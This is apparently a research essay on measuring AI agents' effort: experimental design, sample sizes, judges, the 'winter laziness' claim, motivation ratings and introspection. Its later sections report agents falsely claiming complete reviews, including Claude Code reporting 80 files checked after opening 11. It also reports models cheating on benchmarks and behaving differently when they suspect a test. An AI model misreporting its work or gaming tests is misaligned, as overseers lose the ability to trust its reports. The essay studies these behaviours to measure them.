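The typical factor is the effect of moving one standard deviation from the average. The chance row is the easiest to estimate, because five runs of an identical prompt can differ only by chance. The third row is estimated from differences in a wording's effect between topics. If the second wording raises effort by 10% on tidal power but by 80% on peat fires, and chance is too small to explain the gap, that wording affects the two topics differently.

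Suppose the researcher had used one wording and one run per topic, as most users do. The variance between topics would be 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.95, and the topics themselves would account for only 53% of it. Running the same prompt 25 times would reduce the chance part from 0.25 to 0.01 and raise the topics' share to 70%. Spreading those 25 runs over five wordings, as the crossed design does, would also reduce the wording part from 0.20 to 0.04 and raise the topics' share to 91%.

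Some repeats are still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how to size benchmarks, points out that a design with single runs can't measure its own noise, and uses three runs. A small pilot can show how to divide the budget between topics, wordings and repeats. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that a plan with one wording and three calls per question had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a pilot of 30 questions. Repeats are probably more useful for agents, whose runs vary more than answers to multiple-choice questions.

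The topic variance still combines required work with the topic effect. To separate them, the researcher can add measured properties of each topic to the equation, such as its required work, how often it appears in the training data, the model's estimate of success, and its place in the model's ranking. But 40 topics is a small sample for estimating the effects of that many properties, which also tend to be correlated. The regression can suggest which explanation to test, but testing it still requires changing one feature at a time.

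### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the logarithm of token use has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median. A researcher wants to detect a 20% increase in effort with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding it if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is

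$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{(\ln 1.2)^2} \approx 118$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table gives the same calculation for other differences, and for the smaller spread that Smékal found in identical reruns of coding tasks:

| Increase to detect | Runs per condition, standard deviation 0.5 | Runs per condition, Smékal's spread (0.29) |
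|---|---|---|
| 10% | 432 | 148 |
| 20% | 118 | 40 |
| 50% | 24 | 8 |
| 100% | 8 | 3 |

(The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when that number is very small.) A handful of runs can therefore confirm a twofold gap, but detecting effects as small as the one in Du's experiment takes dozens.

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs on the same topic are not independent. Suppose that 20 of the 40 topics in the crossed design are about AI and 20 are about animals. Each group has 500 runs, more than four times the 118 in the formula, but they cover only 20 topics, and topics differ for many reasons unrelated to AI. After averaging over wordings and repeats, the variance between topics is 0.55, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.55 / 20), or about 0.23. The experiment has 80% power only if agents work about 1.9 times as much on one group as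 on the other.

A change within each topic is far easier to detect. If the researcher runs the whole design twice, once with an encouraging statement about success and once with a discouraging one, each topic serves as its own comparison and the differences between topics cancel out. If the effect of the statement varies across topics with a standard deviation of 0.2, the researcher could detect a change of about 12% with the 2,000 runs. This is a strong reason to change what an agent reads about a topic instead of comparing one set of topics with another.

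### Time limits and other cut-offs

A time limit can hide extra effort or turn it into failure, as Du's 20-minute limit did. If an agent would have worked for 12 minutes on one topic and 25 on another, a 20-minute limit reduces the measured ratio from 2.1 to 1.7.

Researchers can fix this by recording why each run ended. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents explore unfamiliar tools, separates runs that reached its limit of 100 actions from runs in which the agent quit. If a limit cuts a run off after 20 minutes, researchers should record it as lasting "at least 20 minutes", just as medical researchers record that a patient still alive at the end of a trial survived at least that long. Leaving these runs out would remove the ones in which the agent worked hardest.

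Measuring effort as tokens per solved task causes a related problem, because the token count includes failed runs. The measure rises when an agent solves fewer tasks, even if it uses no more tokens. In the harder of *ScrambleToolBench*'s two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at the low effort setting and 11,652 at the high one.

### Judges and length

Blind judges are supposed to measure quality separately from effort. If they reward length, their scores become a second measure of effort, and padding a report will raise its score. A longer output is not necessarily a better one. In *An Experimental Design Approach*, agents that used more tokens wrote more code, but their results were no better. In *TaxoBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol arranged papers into the deepest hierarchies of any model, close to the depth that experts used. Its groupings still agreed least with the experts'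 because it split the papers into too many small groups.

A researcher can test the judges for this fault by giving them pairs of reports that are identical except for padding added to one. A judge with no bias towards length should not prefer the padded copy. If a judge often chooses it, the researcher should give that judge clearer instructions or replace it.

One AI judge isn't enough. When Messing analysed three AI judges' ratings on a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. These were simple judgements of whether a response was safe, so the shares could be very different for research reports.

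### Unequal required work

Counting steps is a poor way to match tasks for difficulty. *SciExplore* (2026), which tests agents on scientific databases, found that questions with more retrieval steps weren't consistently harder for the models. Two tasks that each need five steps may therefore require very different amounts of work.

A researcher can estimate how much work each topic requires by limiting the agent to, for example, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 output tokens and having blind judges assess the reports. The required work is the smallest limit that usually produces an acceptable report. If reports on tidal power and peat fires both become acceptable at 20,000 tokens, but without a limit the agent uses 40,000 on tidal power and 6,000 on peat fires, then it does too much on the first and too little on the second. The estimate depends on how well the judges assess the reports, and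 an agent that knows its limit may plan differently, but this method is better than assuming that equal prompts need equal work.

### Silent changes to the model

A provider may update or replace the model during an experiment. If the researcher runs all the tidal power reports on Monday and all the peat fire reports on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the topic. Running the reports in random order spreads the effect of any change evenly across the topics. Repeating one fixed task every day helps reveal when the model changed.

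*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, shows how to prevent part of the problem. It used a single provider for its DeepSeek model, with no fallback to another, because providers may run compressed versions of the same model that behave differently. It also recorded the version of each software library with every run.

Researchers testing a routed model have to decide whether to measure the whole system or a single model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted answers from the fallback model in its score for Fable 5. Such a score reflects what a user gets, but it can't show whether Fable 5 itself works less on biology. To test that, researchers have to exclude the fallback runs and report how many there were for each topic.

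### When the agent suspects a test

Test awareness can produce a false effect when one condition looks more artificial than another, as may have happened with the forbidden shortcut in Goodhart Labs' arithmetic experiment. The effect could be large, since the line peralice described, which mentioned a benchmark, cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. If only one of two topics made the model suspect a test, a researcher might see a roughly fivefold difference in behaviour that was due to the suspicion rather than the subject matter.

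That result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. There were also few places to look for such a drop, because Fable 5.2 cheated often in only two of the environments in Goodhart Labs' benchmark.

Models may behave worse when they suspect a test, so researchers can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it improves behaviour. *models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it recognised an environment as contrived. It often took the task for a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or for a simulation without consequences. An agent might work much longer on a research topic if it sees the topic as a puzzle, or stop early if it sees no consequences.

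Reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this check gives a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without writing it down. A comparison limited to runs with no stated suspicion would still include some in which the model suspected a test.

A better approach is to vary the model's suspicion on purpose. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is evaluating it. To measure this for effort, a researcher can add the line about a benchmark to half of the runs on every topic. If the gap in effort between tidal power and peat fires is the same with and without the line, suspicion is unlikely to be its cause. If the gap is smaller in the runs with the line, part of it probably came from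 one topic looking more like a test.

### The claim that GPT-4 slowed down in winter

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some reported that it had refused tasks since Thanksgiving. One early motivational explanation was that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested whether the stated month affects how much GPT-4 Turbo writes. He asked the model to program a machine-learning task without using libraries, and told it in the system prompt that the month was either May or December. He collected 477 completions for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test put the probability of chance alone producing a gap that large below 0.00000023.

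Other people had trouble reproducing the result. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that a t-test assumes the lengths follow a bell curve, and these did not. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven".

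Despite Arawjo's objection, a t-test is usually safe with 477 completions per month, because the averages should follow a bell curve closely even if the individual lengths don't. Failing to find the difference in a repeat of the experiment is weak evidence against it unless there are enough runs. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a repeat would need about 140 completions per month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

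The more serious error was treating a difference between two prompts as a difference between two seasons. Running one prompt 477 times gives a very precise measurement for that prompt only. The effects of Weinberger and Hozez's paraphrases differed by far more than 5%, so a gap that small isn't surprising. Lynch could have tested the winter theory by using all twelve months on several tasks. If the model had learned about the seasons, answers should also have been short in November and January, and their length should have recovered by spring. If the names of the months merely had small effects of their own, the short answers would have been scattered at random through the year.

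The model itself may also have changed between the spring and December, which would be a simpler explanation for the difference users saw. As CIO Dive noted, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had already found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed over time, in some cases becoming much worse. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, denied that the change was intentional and called model behaviour unpredictable. Even if Lynch's result was real, a 5% shorter program would not explain why ChatGPT had begun to refuse tasks.

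## Whether reported motivation matches behaviour

A researcher could check whether an agent prefers tidal power to peat fires by asking how motivated it is to research each topic. Asking takes far fewer resources than running hundreds of trials, but the answer is only useful if it predicts how the agent then works. *Motivation in Large Language Models*, by Omer Nahum and three colleagues, tests such reports on a large scale and concludes that models behave as if they have motivation.

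### Asking five models about 1,305 tasks

Nahum and colleagues assembled 1,305 tasks in 15 categories, from writing a mystery story to counting from one to a billion. They tested five models of the 2024 generation: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model rated its motivation for each task from 1 to 100 and briefly explained its rating. In a separate session it did the task, then rated how motivated it had been. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including effort. The models had no tools and their answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, so the study doesn't cover long searches.

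The ratings were fairly stable. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average and typically differed by about five points, or 16 for Llama. The models used the whole scale, although training to be helpful might have led them to rate everything near 100. A task's category explained 68% of the variance in ratings, with programming tasks near the top and repetitive ones near the bottom.

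A stable rating doesn't by itself show how motivated the model is. A model trained on text that describes counting to a billion as boring could give that task the same low rating every time.

### How much a rating predicts

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common:

| Measure of the answer | Correlation with rating before the task | Variance shared | Correlation with rating after the task | Variance shared |
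|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged effort | 0.31 | 10% | 0.44 | 19% |
| Judged completion | 0.37 | 14% | 0.45 | 20% |
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 11% | 0.41 | 17% |
| Length in tokens | 0.18 | 3% | 0.30 | 9% |

If the measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 means that the task with the higher rating also has the higher effort score in about 60% of pairs of tasks. For length, the figure is about 56%. A rating therefore predicts effort on any single task poorly, even though the relationship across all 1,305 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

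The rating given before the task is the fairer test of whether reported motivation matches behaviour. When the model gave the later rating, it could see its own answer, and the prompt asked for a rating "based on your answer", so it could give a thin answer a low rating just as any other reader would.

The 1,000-token limit may have hidden part of the relationship with answer length. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of them. The effort scores may also reflect more than effort. GPT-4o scored only the finished text, and its effort scores correlated at 0.81 with its quality scores. A capable model could earn a high effort score on an easy task without doing much work.

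### Choosing between tasks

In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues offered each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to choose one task from each pair and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. On average, the chosen task's rating from the earlier sessions was about 12 points higher than the other task's. When a model changed its choice on a second attempt, the two tasks' ratings did not differ significantly.

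Ratings predicted choices more strongly in some models than in others. A ten-point lead in the ratings roughly tripled the odds that GPT-4o would choose a task, but raised Llama's odds by only about a fifth. Across the five models, the chosen task had the higher rating in 57.6% of pairs. This probably understates the agreement, because pairs with equal ratings seem to count as misses. GPT-4o Mini's figure was only 49.2%, although the tasks it chose were rated eight points higher on average than those it rejected.

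These results are good evidence that a model's ratings and choices have something in common, but they don't show what it is. A model that picks the task it rated higher also may not work on it for longer than it would on the other task.

### Rating difficulty under another name

The researchers deliberately included 169 tasks that required physical action, which a language model can't take, and 70 that a model should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. "Physical", "illegal" and "unethical" were among the most typical words in the explanations of the lowest ratings. When a model rates such a task low and then writes a short, unhelpful answer, the low rating may reflect that the model can't or shouldn't do the task.

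Tasks like these could produce the whole correlation with effort. Suppose that 80% of the tasks are feasible, with an average rating of 85 and an average effort score of 5.8, and the rest average 40 and 4.7. Suppose also that ratings and effort are completely unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 15 points and 1 point. The correlation across all the tasks is then 0.31, the same as in the study. (These figures are invented, but they give overall averages of 76 and 5.6, close to the real averages of 75 and 5.6.)

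Calculating the correlation within each category, or at least without the impossible and forbidden tasks, would test this. If a model worked harder on the stories it rated higher than on other stories, feasibility would be a much less likely explanation. Nahum and colleagues do not report within-category correlations. Their data should allow them to be calculated, since category leaves 32% of the variance in ratings unexplained and, judging by the retest correlation, noise accounts for less than half of that.

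Comparing stories only with other stories would still leave differences in how much work each task requires. A two-chapter drama needs more words than a limerick, regardless of the model's motivation. The judged effort scores partly avoid this problem, but the token counts don't.

### Wanting and being able

The models also rated five components of motivation: interest, challenge, value, mastery (confidence in completing the task) and fear of doing it poorly. Factor analysis, which reduces many ratings to a few underlying dimensions, grouped interest, challenge and value into one factor, which the researchers call "want". Mastery and low fear formed another, which they call "able".

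"Want" resembles one explanation for unequal effort, preference for the task, and "able" resembles another, perceived tractability. Both predicted overall motivation, with coefficients of 0.40 for "want" and 0.24 for "able". If a model's ratings mean the same thing for research topics, a low motivation rating for peat fires could reflect little interest, a low expectation of success, or both. A researcher would need separate ratings for "want" and "able" to tell which.

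The stopping rule from the tractability explanation multiplies the value of success by how much further work raises its probability, so it predicts that a model has no reason to start a fascinating task at which it is certain to fail. In the study, the two factors added up instead of multiplying. The interaction term was −0.009, close to zero and negative where the rule predicts a positive value. This is only a loose test, because confidence in completing a task is not the same as the gain from a little more work.

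The two factors also overlap more than their names imply. Before the researchers separated them, a single dimension accounted for 76% of the variance in the five ratings, and a second added only 15%. A model that rated a task as interesting also tended to rate itself as able to do it, with a correlation of 0.60 between interest and mastery. The model gave all five ratings and the overall one in a single answer, so it may have made the later numbers fit the earlier ones. Tasks chosen to be fascinating but nearly impossible, or dull but easy, would separate the factors better.

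### Repeating what people say about such tasks

A model could also produce sensible ratings by repeating how people talk about work. Its training text contains many complaints about data entry and much enthusiasm for planning holidays. One model described itself as highly motivated to plan a holiday because the task was fun and creative.

To compare the ratings with human expectations, Nahum and colleagues showed 60 of the tasks to 162 people. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be, and others judged how motivated an AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the first set of judgements and 0.39 with the second. The two sets of human judgements were essentially unrelated to each other. (The researchers chose tasks evenly from across the range of ratings, which probably made these correlations higher than they would be for a random sample.)

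In the clearest example, people expected humans to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems to be unmotivated. The models reported high motivation, although they could not physically do the work. Their rating is easier to explain as a learned association with volunteering than as a description of what they would do.

A model's ratings could still predict its behaviour if it produced them by imitating people. A model that has learned that people find alphabetising tedious might also avoid alphabetising or do it carelessly. In that case, anyone else's rating of the task would also predict the model's behaviour.

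This suggests testing whether one model's ratings predict another model's effort. If GPT-4o's ratings predicted Llama's effort as well as Llama's own ratings did, Llama's reports would add nothing specific to Llama. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues that hints at the answer. It found that models stated nearly identical values but that their behaviour often diverged from those values, though it covered general values rather than ratings of tasks.

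### Ten ways to motivate a model

The most useful part of the study for explaining effort is an experiment that kept the tasks the same. Nahum and colleagues put one of ten short prefixes in front of each task. Eight should motivate a person, for example by promising a $1,000 reward or threatening punishment. The other two described the task as meaningless or the effort as futile. These are the averages across the five models:

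| Prefix | Motivation before the task (1–100) | Judged effort (1–7) | Overall performance (1–7) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.56 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.54 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.58 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.54 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.42 | 5.22 | 523 |
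| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.43 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.96 | 4.87 | 411 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.38 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 381 |

The two demotivating prefixes lowered average reported motivation, and in every model they also lowered judged effort, performance and answer length. Describing the task as meaningless shortened answers by 30% on average, and describing the effort as futile shortened them by 14%. This is the study's clearest sign that reported motivation and effort can change together when the task stays the same.

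All eight motivating prefixes raised average reported motivation, but they seldom improved the models' performance. The researchers describe the effects as mixed, but performance fell significantly in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and motivating prefix and rose significantly in only one, when Gemini's prompt mentioned a competition. Judged effort rose significantly in five combinations.

Reported motivation and behaviour differed most under the threat of punishment. Llama's motivation rating before the task rose from 68 to 85, but its judged effort fell from 5.5 to 3.8 and its answers shrank from 527 tokens to 303. Refusals could explain part of this drop, since they are short and score badly, but the higher rating still did not predict it. Across the eight motivating prefixes, average reported motivation and average judged effort were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), though eight points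 are too few for a precise estimate.

GPT-4o was an exception to the general pattern. With the futility prefix, its reported motivation rose from 82 to 86, but its answers became shorter and slightly worse. When the researchers described one of two tasks as futile, GPT-4o chose that task only 24.7% of the time, so its choices were consistent with its reduced effort but not with its reported motivation.

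Some of the reported ratings need checking. GPT-4o Mini's average ratings before and after the task are identical to three decimal places under all ten prefixes, and so are GPT-4o's and Gemini's under the threat of punishment. One set may have replaced the other by mistake. Llama's ratings under threat and GPT-4o's for futility don't have this problem.

### Motivation or instruction

Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivational framing changes behaviour. Their experiment supports this, because the prefix was the only difference between the prompts. It doesn't show that the prefix worked by changing something like motivation, since a model might have followed it as an instruction.

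The futility prefix describes the task as probably too hard for the model, but it also includes the phrase "no point in trying hard". A model that follows instructions would do less work after reading this, even if it expected to succeed. The shorter answers are therefore consistent with the tractability explanation but are not a clean test of it.

An instruction can raise effort without changing the reward. When Zhou and Ackerman tested an instruction urging effort, both versions of the prompt offered the same prize (funding for a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital), so the better writing must have come from the instruction.

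Two further comparisons could separate the effect of motivation from the effect of instruction. One is to add a plain request for a brief answer and see whether reported motivation also falls. If it does, the reports partly reflect how much work the prompt asks for. The other is to compare individual tasks under the same prefix. If the prefix reduces effort by reducing motivation, effort should fall most on the tasks whose motivation ratings fall most. The study collected the data for this comparison but reports only averages for each prefix.

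### Reports and choices in newer models

The study does not appear to have been replicated on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assesses the possible welfare of AI systems, compared the tasks the model reported preferring with those it chose to perform. The model's reports were largely consistent with one another, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

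The restriction to harmless tasks affects how closely words and actions appear to match. In its own tests, Anthropic had Mythos Preview choose between pairs from a set of 3,600 tasks and ranked the tasks by how often the model chose them. It then repeated the test with different wordings, including one that did not ask the model to carry out its choice. The new rankings correlated with the original at between 0.73 and 0.89, except when the prompt asked which task was most helpful. Agreement between words and actions looks much better here, but the set included harmful tasks, which ranked at the bottom and would raise the correlation in the same way as the forbidden tasks in Nahum and colleagues' set. The two assessments also used different tasks and methods, so this may not be the only reason their results differ.

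In Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview's choices leaned towards difficult tasks, more strongly than those of the earlier Claude models tested. This counts against one simple version of the difficulty explanation, in which a model's preferences reflect only how easy it finds a task, because such a model should prefer easy tasks.

Eleos also found that Mythos Preview wrote "corporate positivity-speak" without protest when a user asked for it, although the model had listed such text as something it would write only reluctantly. When the prompt added that the user didn't care whether the work got done, the model declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones. A stated dislike may therefore predict behaviour only when the user leaves the model free to stop, as people often do when they ask an agent for a report and let it decide when the report is finished.

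Newer models' behaviour parallels the low ratings that older models gave repetitive tasks. Wang and colleagues found that aversion to tedious tasks grew with the models' general capability. But either the short or the long version of each task was an acceptable answer to the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would abandon a long task after agreeing to finish it.

For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic generated families of tasks in which only one feature varied, such as difficulty or stakes. Claude Mythos 5.1 preferred tasks with higher stakes and tasks that left it free to decide the outcome. It also slightly preferred harder tasks, although it avoided the very hardest more than its predecessor did. This design is better for studying effort than Nahum and colleagues' correlations, because comparing tasks within a family avoids most of the differences between categories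 that complicate those correlations. But neither system card compares these preferences with how long the model worked.

Such a comparison would also be relevant to the self-relevance hypothesis, because questions about AI alignment and introspection were among the favourite tasks of Mythos 5.1 and several other recent Claude models. For each question, researchers could record the model's rating, its choice and the length of its search, then check whether the rating and choice together predict search length better than the choice alone.

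## Whether an agent can know why it tried less

An agent returns a three-minute report on peat fires, and its user asks what happened. The agent replies that it opened three pages, that it could have tried harder, and that it found this topic less interesting. Each of these three claims needs a different check. The log shows how many pages the agent opened. Comparing the run with others shows whether the agent could have done more, since three pages may be all the topic needs. To learn whether a lack of interest cut the work short, someone has to change the supposed cause and rerun the task.

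### What the agent did

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a false claim of this kind by Anthropic's Claude Code. The coding agent had to check 80 files, opened 11 of them and reported all 80 as done. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that this had happened to one user. In the summer of 2026, a week after the Fortune article, *内卷的尽头竟然是摆烂！新研究发现AI已经学会摸鱼了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, wrongly described the incident as a recent Berkeley experiment in which researchers had given the agent its instructions. Fortune does not name the user or publish the log, so the figures rest on the user's account as relayed by Russell.

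There is much better evidence that agents behave this way. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, then compared its answer with the log. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The 1,140 runs ended as follows:

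| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. At most 47% of these claims were true, and that figure assumes that all 366 agents that opened every file made the claim. The share would probably be higher on ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness and found that simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour.

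These agents misdescribed something they could have checked in the record of their own tool calls, which was available to them when they wrote their reports. This is a reason to be cautious about their statements when they have no record to check.

A log shows that text reached the agent, but not how the agent interpreted it. Some agents in the proof task certified a faulty proof after restating the bad step in its correct form, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A log of actions also doesn't show whether the actions worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The agent had made the change, but the page still requested only 100 results, a mistake that only running the search would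 have exposed.

### How hard it tried

Whether an agent tried hard depends on what it does in other runs and what it is able to do. An agent that starts each task in a new conversation has seen none of its other runs, so if it says it tried less than usual, it can't be relying on memory of those runs.

Models are also poor at estimating their own effort in advance. Bai and colleagues had models predict how many tokens they would need to fix software bugs. The predictions were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

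Other runs are better evidence. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Tech Newsday's *Developers report declining reliability in Anthropic's Claude Code tool* reports that the average number of times the agent read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to about two. The sessions covered different work in different months, so changes in the tasks could explain part of the drop. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks would have ruled this out.

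According to the website VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo also quoted the agent's reply to a correction, "That was lazy and wrong". The logs support "lazy" as a description of how much the agent had done, but the word doesn't explain why it did so little. Nolan reports that Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. The agent mentioned none of these in the quoted reply.

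### How a fluent explanation can miss the cause

People also give confident but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they named it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

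Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining why they chose a product apply a common theory about what makes someone choose one, and mistake the result for a memory of their own choice. Their evidence was that observers who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. The argument covers only the causes of a choice, so a shopper may still know which stockings she was looking at and how much she liked them.

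A language model has learned from so many human explanations that it can produce a plausible one for almost anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It could repeat this common human explanation without observing its own computation.

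To find the real cause, researchers change one possible cause at a time. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the review's contents with something mundane. Removing only the ethical content reduced warnings to 35%, about three times the largest drop from any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

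The same experiment shows why this method is hard to use. The warnings fell to about 3% of runs only after the researchers removed several possible causes together. Some causes had no visible effect until a stronger one was gone. An experimenter may also change more than intended. For example, deleting a passage about human rights also removes a legal risk.

### Experiments on introspection

A model could in principle explain why it stopped more accurately than a well-read person who was guessing. As it reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and can draw on them later in the same conversation, so traces of whatever made it stop may still be available when the user asks why. Those traces are gone if the user asks in a new conversation, if the harness has replaced the history with a summary, or if a different model answers.

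Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can use such traces in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

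Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it stopped. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model more often said it had meant the word, and could even make up a reason for a word it hadn't chosen. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on something other than the text.

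In a 2026 follow-up, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on large open-weight models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". An agent with this ability might detect that something had cut its search short and then guess the cause.

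To show that a model has special access to itself, a study must show that it knows something about itself that an outsider does not. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of the answer. They then trained a different model to make the same predictions from the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted accordingly. But the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, including those with longer answers, and an hour of research is far longer than anything in the study.

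*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) used a stricter comparison and found no evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues asked 21 open-weight models questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. If a model could inspect its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but they didn't. The two studies are compatible, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. They also compared Llama with GPT-4o, which is easier to outperform at predicting Llama than a near-copy of Llama would be.

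The most encouraging evidence that models can explain their motives comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose one flat over another, one loan over another, and so on for holidays and similar options, using random weights for each feature. For example, a model might have learned to weight natural light in a flat heavily and quiet very little. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. After practice at reporting weights, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for decisions that the practice had not covered. Because the weights were random, the models could not have matched them by relying on general knowledge of what people want in a flat.

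A statistician could recover the same weights from the list of choices without asking the model, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe what drives its choices, but once the choices are made, analyzing them is more accurate than asking the model.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a question that researchers could adapt to effort. In one example, a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting food, and adds that they think it is. The assistant agrees. The question is then whether the assistant's conclusion would have been different if the user had kept quiet. The correct answer comes from running the assistant again. Without the user's opinion, it answered "no" in 14 of 15 samples, and with the opinion it answered "yes" in 4 of 5. (Five samples are few. A model that answered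 at random would agree with the user at least four times out of five in about 19% of such tests.)

A research agent might be asked, "Would you have opened at least ten pages if the topic had been tidal power?" Anyone can check its answer by running the agent on that topic, but there is no comparable check for its answer to "Why did you stop?"

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove a decision

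Reasoning models also write out their reasoning as they work, which resembles thinking aloud. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are more accurate when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

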